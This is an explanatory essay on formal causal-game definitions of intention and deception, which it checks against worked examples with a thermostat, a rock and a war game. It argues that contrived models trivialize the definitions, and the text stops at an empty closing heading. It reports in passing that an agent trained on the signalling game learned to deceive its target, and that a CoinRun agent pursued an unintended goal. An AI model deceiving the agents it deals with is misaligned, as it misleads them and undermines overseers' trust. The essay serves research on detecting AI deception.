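# How contrived causal models can make thermostats and lookup tables count as intending or deceiving

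## What do the formal definitions of intention and deception say?

A structural causal game is a mathematical model of one or more agents acting in an environment. It combines a diagram of causes and effects, equations that calculate the effects from their causes, and a score for how well each agent does. Since 2023 researchers have used these models to define, in terms that a computer can check, when an artificial agent intends an outcome and when it deceives another agent. These definitions are appealing partly because they avoid the question of whether software has a mind. They refer only to policies, payoffs and what would happen if some part of the world were different.

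Under these definitions, whether a system intends or deceives depends on how someone has modelled it. A person who is free to choose the variables and the scores can build a model in which a thermostat intends to warm the room, a scarecrow deceives the crows, or a lookup table (a stored list that pairs each possible input with one response) intends or deceives. How damaging such models are depends a good deal on the exact wording of the definitions.

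On the usual philosophical account, misleading someone counts as deception only if it is intentional. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, on which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Some researchers drop the intention. A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception by its causal effects alone, so a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that shift the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. That is easier to test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates whether a system can produce deceptive outcomes from whether deception explains why the system selected the behaviour, and a definition based on effects alone does not settle the second question.

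### Causal graphs, settings and policies

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its causes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to handle chance, which is to put all the randomness into background variables that have no causes inside the model and calculate everything else from them. A *setting* assigns a value to every background variable, and so fixes every chance outcome in the model.

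An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations from outside. For example, suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees. Taping the switch to "on" is a hard intervention, which sets the switch to a constant value and removes the arrow from temperature to switch. Rewiring the switch to a timer is a soft intervention, which gives the switch a new equation. Neither changes variables upstream of the switch, such as the weather.

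To represent choices as well as causes, the modeller sorts the variables into three kinds. *Chance variables* stand for the environment. *Utility variables* hold an agent's payoffs as real numbers. *Decision variables* stand for what an agent does, and they have no equation. Under the formal definition in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the model specifies, for each decision variable, only what information the agent has when it decides. A *policy* is a rule that maps this information to a choice, and it takes the place of the missing equation. A policy and a setting together determine the value of every variable. The policy's expected utility is the average of the payoffs over all settings, weighted by each setting's probability.

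The result is a *structural causal influence model* if there is one agent, and a *structural causal game* if there are several, each with its own decisions and utilities. The formalism is still used in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which presents both types in much this form.

In games, unlike in ordinary causal models, the effect of a change can depend on whether the agents learn of it before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, gains 5 from a job offer, and loses 1 (if hard-working) or 2 (if lazy) by going to university. The firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. In one Nash equilibrium (a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own alone), every worker gets a degree and the firm hires graduates. If the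 worker is forced into university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff in that equilibrium is 3.5. If the firm is told instead that a lottery will send half of all workers to university, it knows that a degree carries no information about temperament and hires everybody, so the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. The definitions of intention and belief both use the announced kind of change, in which the agent knows about the change and can choose its policy accordingly.

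### Intentionally causing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases its definition of intention on whether an agent would still have acted if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not have watered them if they had been certain to grow anyway, so she intended them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the payout had been guaranteed. He therefore intended the payout but not the destruction of the car, although he foresaw both.

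The simple test fails for people who act on several reasons at once. Alice donates to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill, but she would keep the money if donating brought only one of those benefits. The paper leaves this example informal, so suppose, with made-up numbers, that each benefit is worth 2 and the donation costs 3. Donating then gives 6 − 3 = 3, and keeping the money gives 0. If one benefit were guaranteed anyway, keeping the money would give 2, so Alice would still donate and that benefit fails the test. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would give 4, so she would not donate and the pair passes.

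Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to some larger set of outcomes that passes as a group. This rule alone would count far too many outcomes. For example, Alice's donation also signs her up for a newsletter, and the set "tax deduction, good reputation, newsletter" passes too. They exclude such outcomes by requiring *subset-minimality*, which means that no smaller set within the set also passes. The tax deduction and good reputation pass without the newsletter, so the newsletter never belongs to a minimal set.

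Luck causes a further difficulty. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system whose payoff is 1 when its user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, watches anything that matches the preference, and watches addictive content whatever the preference. In a variant, the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which automatically earns the system a high payoff. It would be odd to say the system intends the "viewing" that happens during sleep, since that happens whatever the system shows.

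Their remedy is to fix an outcome only in some settings. A *contextual intervention* fixes a variable at a chosen value in a listed set of settings and lets its ordinary equation determine it in all the others. Subset-minimality applies to the list of settings as well as to the set of variables. Fixing "the user watches" during sleep changes nothing, so no minimal list includes the sleep setting. The system therefore does not intend the viewing in that setting.

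The full definition (Definition 6 in the paper) concerns an agent that follows a policy π in an influence model. It uses a set of variables O, a setting e, and a *reference set* of alternative policies that were open to the agent. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of O in setting e if these conditions hold.

1. *Superset.* There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and for each variable in Y there is a list of settings. The setting e is on the list of every variable in O.
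2. *Inequality.* For some alternative policy π′ in the reference set,

   EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed)

   where EU is expected utility and "with Y fixed" means that each variable in Y takes, in the settings on its list, the value it would have had under π.
3. *Subset-minimality.* No smaller Y and no shorter list of settings satisfies the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent gets. The right side is what it would get by doing something else if π's effects on Y happened anyway. If the alternative is then at least as good, those effects are why the agent didn't choose it.

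The paper describes the reference set only as policies the agent could have followed instead, but the choice of these policies matters. In the recommender example, ignoring sleep, a system that always shows addictive content has an expected utility of 1, while a policy of always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.5. Fixing "the user watches" in the setting where the user prefers drama raises the comedy policy's expected utility to 1, so the system intends the user to watch in that setting. Using a policy of always showing drama, the same reasoning shows that the system also intends the user to watch in the setting where the user prefers comedy.

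But another policy, which matches each user's taste, also earns 1 with nothing fixed. If it were the only alternative in the reference set, the empty set would already satisfy the inequality, so no larger set could be minimal and the system would intend nothing. Ward and colleagues conclude that the system does intend the viewing. That fits their definition if one suitable alternative is enough and minimality applies to each alternative separately. The calculations here use their payoffs but are not theirs.

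The definition does exclude some things outright. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the model. Roughly, some other decision would have led to a different outcome. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacked this guarantee, so an agent could intend a stroke of luck beyond its control. They also prove that the graph must contain a directed path from the decision, through the outcome, to a utility variable. An outcome that makes no difference to the agent's score can never count. (The paper adds a behavioural version of intention, which looks at how a system changes its policy and needs no utility function.)

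### Belief and the clauses of deception

Deception also involves belief, which the researchers define by behaviour rather than mental state. In the 2023 abstract by Ward and colleagues, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. A proposition can be any true-or-false statement about the values of the variables. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use the same definition with "observed" in place of "knew". To apply the test, the modeller lets the agent see whether the proposition holds, works out what the agent would then do, and compares that with what it actually does.

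An agent that would act the same either way fails the test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts these definitions for a scheme that grades the risk of deception research, and describes such an agent's belief as unidentifiable from its behaviour. The definition of deception treats an agent with no belief the same as one whose behaviour does not reveal its belief, although these are different conditions.

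In the wording of Sahbane and colleagues, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

The intention clause in the 2023 abstract uses the phrase "intends to bring about", which comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The experiments paper uses "intentionally causes", so the 2024 definition can be used there directly.

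Two examples in the abstract show why the definition of deception includes conditions on intention and belief. In the first, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiving crew forms a false belief. Ward and colleagues do not count this as deception, because the sender did not intend to cause the mistake. In the second, a tennis umpire, whose observation of the ball is accurate 99% of the time, calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intentionally caused the player's false belief, but also believed the call. This is not deception either, because the definition requires that S does not believe φ.

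The formal clauses are looser than Carson's formula, which requires the deceiver to cause the *false belief* intentionally. They require S to cause T's *decision* intentionally and T to have a false belief, but no clause connects the intention to the belief. The explanation of the submarine case depends on this missing connection.

### The war game

Both 2023 papers work through the same example. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and knows which. It can defend or retreat. A target sees the action but not the type, and can attack or hold off. The signaller gets 2 if the target holds off. It also gets 1 for taking the action its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

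In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Because the signaller always defends, the target learns nothing from seeing it defend, and not attacking is the right choice nine times out of ten.

The 2024 definition covers models with a single decision, so the target's policy must be held fixed while the signaller's varies. The target's decision then behaves like any chance variable, with the equation "attack if the signaller retreats", and the game reduces to an influence model with two settings, strong and weak. The papers give the payoffs but not these calculations. Always defending earns 2 + 1 = 3 when strong and 2 when weak, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest policy defends when strong and retreats when weak. It earns 3 when strong and 1 when weak, because the target attacks if the signaller retreats,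 so its expected utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

If "no attack" is fixed in the weak setting, an honest signaller can retreat safely and get 3, so its expected utility is 3.0. The table also includes the two remaining policies for comparison.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Expected utility | With "no attack" fixed when weak | With "no attack" fixed in both settings |
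|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Retreat when strong, defend when weak | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the alternative is the honest policy, it earns 2.8 with nothing fixed. This is less than 2.9, so the empty set does not satisfy the inequality. With "no attack" fixed in the weak setting, the honest policy earns 3.0 and the inequality holds. Since the strong setting is not needed, subset-minimality excludes it. The signaller therefore intentionally causes "no attack" when it is weak but not when it is strong. This seems right, because a strong signaller defends under both policies and is attacked under neither, so the absence of an attack gives it no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

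For the false-belief clause, let φ be "the signaller is strong". A target that could see whether φ holds would attack if φ were false and hold off if φ were true. When the signaller always defends, the actual target holds off, as it would if it had seen that φ is true. So it believes φ, and that belief is false when the signaller is weak.

The remaining condition is that the signaller does not believe φ, the proposition that it is strong. The signaller sees its type and defends regardless, so its action does not respond to φ and it does not believe φ. Sahbane and colleagues write at this step that the signaller does not believe that it is weak, which is the wrong proposition. The condition is still met, because a signaller who defends regardless believes neither. Oddly, this definition implies that the signaller has no belief about its own weakness even when it observes it directly.

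All the clauses hold in the weak setting, so the signaller deceives the target in one play out of ten. When Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller on this game without safeguards, it learned the deceptive policy. They also turned the procedure into a program that checks every setting in turn. The program takes the game, the agents' policies, a reference policy and a proposition. The user supplies the game, including its variables and scores.

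### What a contrived model can prove

A user could supply a slightly different model that changes only the signaller's utility, making it 1 for defending and 0 for retreating. (This variant is not in either paper.) Always defending now has an expected utility of 1, and the honest policy has 0.9. Fixing the target's decision at "no attack" doesn't raise the honest policy's expected utility, because attacks no longer affect the signaller's utility. The signaller therefore no longer intends the target's decision, so the intention clause fails and the signaller no longer counts as deceiving, even though both agents behave exactly as before in every setting.

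Here, changing the scoring means the system no longer counts as a deceiver. The same freedom to change the model can also make a system count as one. A *trivializing construction* is a permitted change to the model, with no change to the system, that makes a definition apply to almost anything. The rules for influence models allow many such changes. They require that the graph have no cycles, each variable have a finite range of values, utilities be real numbers, and the background variables be independent of one another. They don't require a utility variable to correspond to anything inside the system, or a decision variable to mark a point where the system could have done something else.

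Ward and colleagues (2024) prove that for any graph with a path from the decision through an outcome to a utility variable, equations exist under which the agent intentionally causes that outcome. In the proof, every variable on the path has a highest and a lowest value, and a high decision leads to a high outcome and a high utility. The agent's policy chooses "high" and every policy in the reference set chooses "low". These alternative policies earn the lowest utility unless the outcome is fixed at "high", in which case they earn the highest. Ward and colleagues present the theorem as a strength because it shows that their condition on the graph leaves no cases out. But it also means that anyone who can draw the path and write the equations can produce a model in which the agent intends the outcome.

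None of this refutes the definition by itself. The definition attributes intention to a system only relative to a causal model, so the fact that a thermostat intends a warm room in one model doesn't show that the actual thermostat does. The objection also needs the premise that nothing rules the model out, so that its result applies to the actual thermostat. A principled reason for rejecting the model would therefore answer the objection.

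Ward and colleagues read the causal model as the agent's own picture of the world. Their example, an old one in philosophy, is Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and in a model that treats them as different people, he did not intend the death. A model that treats them as one person is more accurate, but it is the wrong one for judging what Louis intended. A human being's picture of the world gives the model something to match, but it is hard to say what the model should match for a thermostat. Ward and colleagues warn that assessing the intentions of real systems requires the observer's causal model to correspond to the system's own.

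Starace and colleagues instead appeal to the designer, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its architecture. This would give the thermostat a definite model, but it would also credit the thermostat with its maker's purpose.

Ordinary facts about cause and effect may not determine which model to use either. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that some systems admit two plausible choices of causal variables, only one of which identifies an agent. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), whether a causal model predicts correctly can depend on which concrete actions one counts as interventions on its variables. Neither argument implies that all models are equally good, and a model that gets the heater's effect on the room backwards is still wrong.

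Contrived utility functions look harder to rule out than contrived causal arrows. In the war game, no arrow leaves the signaller's utility variable, so the original and rewritten models give the same moves for every player, provided both contain the same policies. The models differ only in what a signaller who maximised the score would do in changed circumstances. If the signaller knew in advance that no attack was coming, the original payoffs would favour the honest policy, while the rewritten ones would still favour defending. The 2024 definition depends on this difference, so the two models give opposite verdicts. But the difference is calculated from the utility function written into the model, not from whether the real signaller would switch to the honest policy on hearing the news. None of the definition's conditions requires the agent's actual policy to be the best available, or the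 system to change course when a better one turns up.

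## Can a chosen utility function make any system intend what it does?

A household thermostat makes a good test because nobody disputes what it does. Suppose the room reads cold or warm with equal probability, and the thermostat switches a heater on when the reading is cold and off when it is warm. In a cold room, turning the heater on makes the temperature comfortable, and leaving it off keeps the room cold. In a warm room, leaving the heater off keeps the temperature comfortable, and turning it on makes the room hot. A meter records whether the heater used electricity.

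In an influence model the reading, the temperature and the meter are chance variables, and the switch is the decision. Only the reading is random, so there are two settings, cold and warm. The model still needs a utility variable, and the modeller can draw arrows to it from any of the others. (The model and its numbers are not from the literature. The calculations apply the 2024 definition by Ward and colleagues.)

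A device that sees two readings and has two actions can follow four policies.

| Policy | Cold room | Warm room | Probability of comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat's own | on, comfortable | off, comfortable | 1 |
| Always on | on, comfortable | on, hot | 0.5 |
| Always off | off, cold | off, comfortable | 0.5 |
| Reversed | off, cold | on, hot | 0 |

The reversed policy differs from the thermostat's own in both settings, so a comparison with it covers both at once.

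### Five utilities for one thermostat

The obvious utility function is 1 when the temperature is comfortable and 0 otherwise. The thermostat gets 1 and the reversed policy gets 0, so with nothing fixed the inequality 1 ≤ 0 fails. Fixing "comfortable" in only the cold setting or only the warm setting raises the reversed policy to 0.5, and the inequality still fails. Fixing it in both raises the reversed policy to 1, and 1 ≤ 1 holds. Both settings are needed, so the thermostat intentionally causes a comfortable temperature in both. It does not intend to use electricity, because fixing the meter leaves the reversed policy at 0.

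Suppose instead that the utility is 1 if the heater uses electricity in a cold room or saves it in a warm one. The modeller replaces the arrow from temperature to utility with arrows from the meter and the reading. The thermostat still gets a utility of 1 and the reversed policy 0, but fixing the temperature no longer raises the reversed policy's utility. Fixing the meter at "used" in the cold setting and "not used" in the warm one raises it to 1. With this utility, the thermostat therefore intends to use electricity when the room is cold, and the comfortable room is a side effect, like Alice's car in the example of Bob's fire.

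An *action-matching utility* is 1 when the system does what its policy already does, and 0 otherwise. For the thermostat, it is 1 for "on" in a cold room and "off" in a warm one. No arrow runs from the temperature or the meter to this utility, so fixing them changes nothing. The definition also allows the decision and the utility to count as outcomes, and fixing either one gives the reversed policy the same utility as the thermostat's actual policy. The thermostat therefore counts as intending its own switching and the resulting utility, but nothing about the room.

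The other two utilities leave the thermostat with no intentions, because the inequality holds with nothing fixed. If the utility is a constant 1, both policies score 1. If it is negated comfort, which is −1 for a comfortable room and 0 otherwise, the thermostat scores −1 and the reversed policy scores 0.

In the table, "fixed" means fixed in both settings at the values the thermostat produces.

| Utility | Thermostat earns | Reversed policy, nothing fixed | Reversed, temperature fixed | Reversed, meter fixed | Reversed, action fixed | What the thermostat intends in the room |
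|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Comfortable temperature |
| Electricity used when cold, saved when warm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Using and saving electricity |
| Action-matching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nothing beyond its own action |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Negated comfort | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Nothing |

As in the war game, changing the utility function does not change any move, and all five models correctly describe the reading, heater, temperature and meter.

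A constant utility has the opposite effect in the neighbouring literature on agency, where it lets anything count as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function. It notes that every variable then counts as an agent with a constant utility, since no choice could do better than any other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the same point about a reward of zero, and adds that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". The definition of intention avoids this particular problem, because an agent intends something only if some alternative would have done worse, and under a constant utility nothing does worse. But this also means that a modeller can make any system count as having no intentions by giving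 it a constant utility.

### Does the system have to be any good at its goal?

The thermostat's policy is the best available under the first three utilities, but a system with a worse policy can have intentions too. Suppose the heater jams and stays on in both settings, but the modeller still lists other policies as open to it. Under the comfort utility, the jammed heater scores 0.5, because the room ends up comfortable when it started cold and hot when it started warm. The reversed policy scores 0. Fixing "comfortable" in the cold setting raises the reversed policy's score to 0.5, so the required inequality, 0.5 ≤ 0.5, holds and the jammed heater intentionally causes comfort in that setting. It does not intentionally cause comfort in the warm setting, where both policies overheat the room.

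This verdict depends on how one reads the definition. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) compares the agent's action with the *best* alternative in the reference set, both before and after fixing the outcome. On that reading, the jammed heater intends nothing if the reference set includes either the working thermostat's policy, which earns 1 with nothing fixed, or "always off", which earns 0.5. The verdict above instead uses the looser reading from the recommender example, on which one suitable alternative is enough. The proofs by Ward and colleagues support the looser reading because they establish intention relative to one alternative at a time.

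The working thermostat passes on either reading, because under the comfort utility it beats all three alternatives.

Requiring the policy to be optimal does not exclude the jammed heater, because the modeller can choose a utility function that makes it optimal. Halpern has a condition of this kind for actions: an agent performed an action intentionally only if no other action had a higher expected utility. The jammed heater would fail this condition under the comfort utility. But the modeller can switch to a utility that assigns 1 to comfort in a cold room and 0 to everything else. The jammed heater then has an expected utility of 0.5, the highest any policy can reach, and the comparison with the reversed policy gives the same result as before. Another modeller could assign 1 only to a hot temperature in a warm room. The jammed heater is optimal under that utility too. "Always off" scores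 0, or 0.5 with the heat fixed in the warm setting, so the heater now counts as intending to overheat the room.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy in a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives 0 for every action the policy might take in a given state and −1 for every other action. If the policy never randomises, it is the only optimal policy under this reward, and the reward equals the action-matching utility minus 1.

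### The general result

An action-matching utility gives a system intentions only about its own actions, but a different utility gives it intentions about the effects of those actions. Ward and colleagues do not state the next result, but it follows from their definition in a few lines.

*Result.* Let a system follow policy π, and let π give the variable O the value o in a setting e with positive probability. We make two assumptions.

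- Some policy π′ in the reference set would give O a different value in e.
- The utility variable may have arrows from O and from variables that the decision cannot affect and that show whether the setting is e.

Then there is a utility function under which the system intentionally causes O = o in e.

*Proof.* Let the utility be 1 if the setting is e and O = o, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of e.

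1. Policy π produces o in e, so its expected utility is p.
2. With nothing fixed, π′ earns 0, because it gives O some other value in e. Since p ≤ 0 is false, the empty set fails the inequality.
3. With O fixed at o in setting e, π′ earns p. Since p ≤ p, the inequality holds.
4. This fixes one variable in one setting, so the only smaller option is to fix nothing, which failed in step 2. All the conditions of the definition hold.

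For the thermostat, let O be the temperature and e the cold setting. Then p is 0.5, and the utility function is the one that rewards only comfort in a cold room. The new arrows all end at the utility variable, so they cannot create a cycle. No policy can have an expected utility above p, so requiring the policy to be optimal would not block the construction either. On the stricter reading, which uses the best alternative, the proof needs every policy in the reference set to give O a different value in e.

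The result depends on the assumption about arrows. Suppose the utility can depend only on the meter, and equals *a* when electricity is used and *b* when it isn't. The thermostat and the reversed policy each use electricity half the time, so both have expected utility (*a* + *b*)/2 when no variable is fixed. Compared with the reversed policy, the thermostat therefore intends nothing, whatever *a* and *b* are. Adding an arrow from the reading to the utility avoids this problem, and the rules for influence models permit one. Halpern's definition already allows the utility to depend on the reading, because it defines utility on complete worlds, which specify the value of every variable that the model explains. If the setting includes hidden luck, such as a switch that occasionally sticks, the modeller can represent it as a chance variable and let the utility depend on that variable.

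The reversed policy would change four of the thermostat's effects: comfort in the cold room, comfort in the warm room, electricity used in the cold room, and electricity saved in the warm room. A modeller can also combine these outcomes by choosing any of them and defining a utility that gives one point for each chosen effect that occurs. The temperature and the meter do not influence each other, so the reversed policy matches the thermostat's score only if every chosen effect is fixed, and the effects left out never matter. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to choose, counting the choice of none, so the same thermostat can have any of 16 combinations of intentions about its room.

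Ward and colleagues published a counterpart to this result, Theorem 11, which states that any graph with the right path has equations that make the outcome intended. In the proof, they choose the equations along the path as well as the utility, so a defender of the definition could reply that such a model misdescribes any real device. That objection does not apply here, because the heater in this model still heats the room exactly as it does in reality. However, the result here has to assume that a listed alternative would change the outcome, whereas Ward and colleagues choose equations that guarantee it.

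### What the definition still excludes

The inequality and subset-minimality together require the system to do strictly better than at least one policy in the reference set. A system that comes last, or ties for last, therefore intends nothing, which is why the thermostat had no intentions under negated comfort or the constant utility. This requirement can rule out intentions when the model's utility is already settled, but a modeller who is free to choose the utility can easily meet it.

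Theorem 7 sets a firmer limit, because it requires a system's decision to be an actual cause of anything the system intentionally causes. The thermostat does not affect whether the room initially reads cold, so no utility function can make it intend that reading. If a modeller adds a payoff of 1,000 for a cold reading, the expected utility of every policy rises by 500 and fixing the reading changes nothing, so the reading never belongs to a minimal set. No utility function can make the working thermostat intend a cold temperature either, since the definition covers only outcomes that the system's policy produces.

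Ward and colleagues conclude in Corollary 8 that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where that outcome is the same under every policy. This holds when the agent has a single reason for acting, but as stated it fails when two effects of a decision cancel out. Suppose that switching a heater on also starts a ventilation fan, which cools the room by exactly as much as the heater warms it. The temperature is then normal whether the heater is on or off. Suppose also that the utility is 1 if the fan is running and the temperature is normal, and that the device switches the heater on.

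| What is fixed | Fan, if the heater is off | Temperature, if the heater is off | Payoff for "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stopped | Normal | 0 |
| Fan running | Running | Chilly | 0 |
| Normal temperature | Stopped | Normal | 0 |
| Both | Running | Normal | 1 |

Switching on earns 1, so switching off does equally well only when both outcomes are fixed. Both outcomes therefore belong to a minimal set, and the device counts as intentionally causing a normal temperature that would have occurred anyway. The example doesn't contradict Theorem 7, because the test for actual causation allows other variables to be held at their actual values, and with the fan running, switching the heater off would have chilled the room. The proof of the corollary overlooks this. The verdict seems reasonable to me in the human case, where someone runs a fan for fresh air and a heater to offset the chill.

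Theorem 10 requires a path from decision through outcome to utility, which excludes the electricity under the comfort utility because no arrow leads from the meter to the utility. If the modeller adds that arrow, a very small bonus is enough to make the electricity use intended. Suppose the utility is 1 for comfort plus 0.01 for using electricity in a cold room. The thermostat scores 1.005. With comfort fixed in both settings, the reversed policy scores only 1, so the inequality holds only once the meter is also fixed in the cold setting. The thermostat now intends to use electricity. If the bonus is instead a penalty of 0.01, the thermostat scores 0.995 and fixing comfort is enough. Fixing "electricity used" could then only lower an alternative's score, so the electricity is a side effect again. The definition has no degrees of intention, so its verdict doesn't reflect how small the bonus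 or penalty is.

None of these results limits which utility the modeller may choose. This is less of a problem for human agents than it sounds, because the utility is supposed to record what the person wants. Halpern gives the example of a man who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with a woman named Sibella. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's nothing, he intends to kill only Rufus, but if each death is worth 50, he intends to kill both. The act is the same in either case, but letters, confessions or past behaviour could show which utility is his. The thermostat's wiring, however, fits the comfort utility and the electricity utility equally well.

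The reward used to train a system is a natural candidate for its utility, but it can be the wrong one. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained with a reward for getting the coin in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level. On the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. A utility that rewards getting the coin makes the agent intend to get it, at least in comparison with standing still, while one that rewards reaching the end of the level makes the agent intend to reach the end. The two utilities are always equal on the training levels. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

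Other researchers treat the choice of utility as a question of model fit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that any such score describes how well a model fits a system and is not an objective measure. The definition of intention contains no test of fit. Starace and colleagues come closer to such a test when they restate the definition in practical terms and ask what the agent itself would have done differently. A thermostat would fail that practical test because it responds only to the reading, but it still intends comfort under the formal definition.

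## What happens when the decision or its alternatives are invented?

A rock can happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* uses this example to show that something can be ideal for producing an outcome by accident, without being an agent. An ordinary causal model of the rock has two chance variables, its size and the flow of water, with an arrow from size to flow. The definition of intention does not apply to this model because it contains no decision.

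To make the definition apply, a modeller relabels the rock's size as a decision with two options, "fits" and "too small". The rock's policy is "fits". The equation for the flow stays as it was, so the water stops if the rock fits and runs if it is too small. The modeller then adds a utility of 1 if the water stops and 0 if it runs. (This model is not from the literature, and neither are the other calculations in this section unless the text credits them to a source.)

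The rock's policy has a utility of 1. "Too small" has a utility of 0 with nothing fixed, so the empty set fails the inequality. Fixing the flow at "stopped" raises that utility to 1, which satisfies the inequality because 1 ≤ 1. Chance plays no part here, so the modeller has to fix the flow in every setting, and fixing it in fewer would leave "too small" below 1. The path condition holds because arrows run from the size through the flow to the utility. The size is also an actual cause of the stoppage, because a smaller rock would have let the water through. The rock therefore intentionally stops the flow under the 2024 definition.

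A modeller can relabel any chance variable as a decision by treating its existing equation as a policy. The model's predictions stay the same, and the variable's causes become the information that the supposed agent observes. If the variable is partly random, the modeller can give the agent a private source of randomness. For example, a model could treat a cloud as an agent that observes the humidity and decides whether to rain.

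The modeller could also leave the rock's size as a chance variable and make the pipe's width the decision, with "narrow" as the policy and "wide" as the alternative. The pipe then counts as intending to stop the flow. The definition allows only one decision per model, so the modeller would need two models to treat both the rock and the pipe as decision-makers.

Because of the same restriction, a modeller can't produce a contrived verdict by splitting one decision into two. The definition doesn't cover a model that splits the thermostat's choice into "change the heater or leave it" and then "on or off". Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work, but they point out that a single decision can stand for the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, so a modeller can still treat a sequence of actions as one choice.

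Requiring a model to predict accurately does not rule out the rock's second option. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) accepts that there is no uniquely correct set of variables, but argues that a bad choice leads to inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions. In one of its examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. Two values for the push are enough to predict whether the door opens. If he has also left on an alarm that any push will trigger, the model needs a third value to distinguish a normal push from no push. By this standard, "too small" belongs in the model of the rock, because a smaller rock would let water through. The label "decision" adds the claim that the rock could have selected a different size, and predictions about the water don't test that claim.

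*Discovering Agents* objects that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification. It proposes a test for telling decisions from other variables, which the 2024 definition lacks. The rock fails this test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

### An option that is never taken

The rock's intention depends on "too small", an option the rock never takes. If the reference set contained only "fits", that policy would earn 1 with nothing fixed, so the empty set would satisfy the inequality and the rock would intend nothing.

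Halpern guards against this for actions by counting an action as intended only if at least one other action was possible. A person having an epileptic seizure could not have done otherwise, so the seizure is not intended. Whether someone with a gun to his head acts intentionally depends on whether the model includes the option of refusing and being killed. Halpern sets aside the question of free will and assumes that agents always have choices. That assumption is reasonable for people, but it doesn't help a modeller decide whether a rock has choices.

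By contrast, the 2024 paper's appendix requires every variable to have at least two possible values, so anything labelled a decision automatically has an alternative. A modeller who thinks the rock had no alternative can't express this by listing only one size, and must instead either avoid calling the size a decision or leave "too small" out of the reference set.

The result also depends on which unused option the modeller invents. Suppose a shop's telephone line plays the same recording, "We open at nine", to every caller, and the utility is 1 if the caller learns the opening time. This is a lookup table with one response, so the modeller has to invent any alternative. If the alternative is the same message in a different voice, it also earns 1, and the line counts as intending nothing. If the alternative is silence, it earns 0 with nothing fixed and 1 with "the caller learns the time"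 fixed, so the line counts as intending to inform its callers.

Unused options also cause problems when the agent is a person. Halpern notes that if Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob seems to deserve no praise, even though he could have shot Tom. The same problem arises for intention. Suppose Bob assigns a utility of 1 to Tom's survival and 0 to his death. Doing nothing then has a utility of 1 and shooting has a utility of 0, but shooting would also have a utility of 1 if Tom's survival were held fixed. Bob therefore counts as intentionally causing Tom to live by sitting in his chair. That would be a fair description if Bob had been holding a gun and deciding whether to shoot, but a strange one if shooting Tom had never occurred to him. The right list of options depends on what Bob was actually choosing between, and the telephone line wasn't choosing between anything.

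### Which alternatives belong in the reference set?

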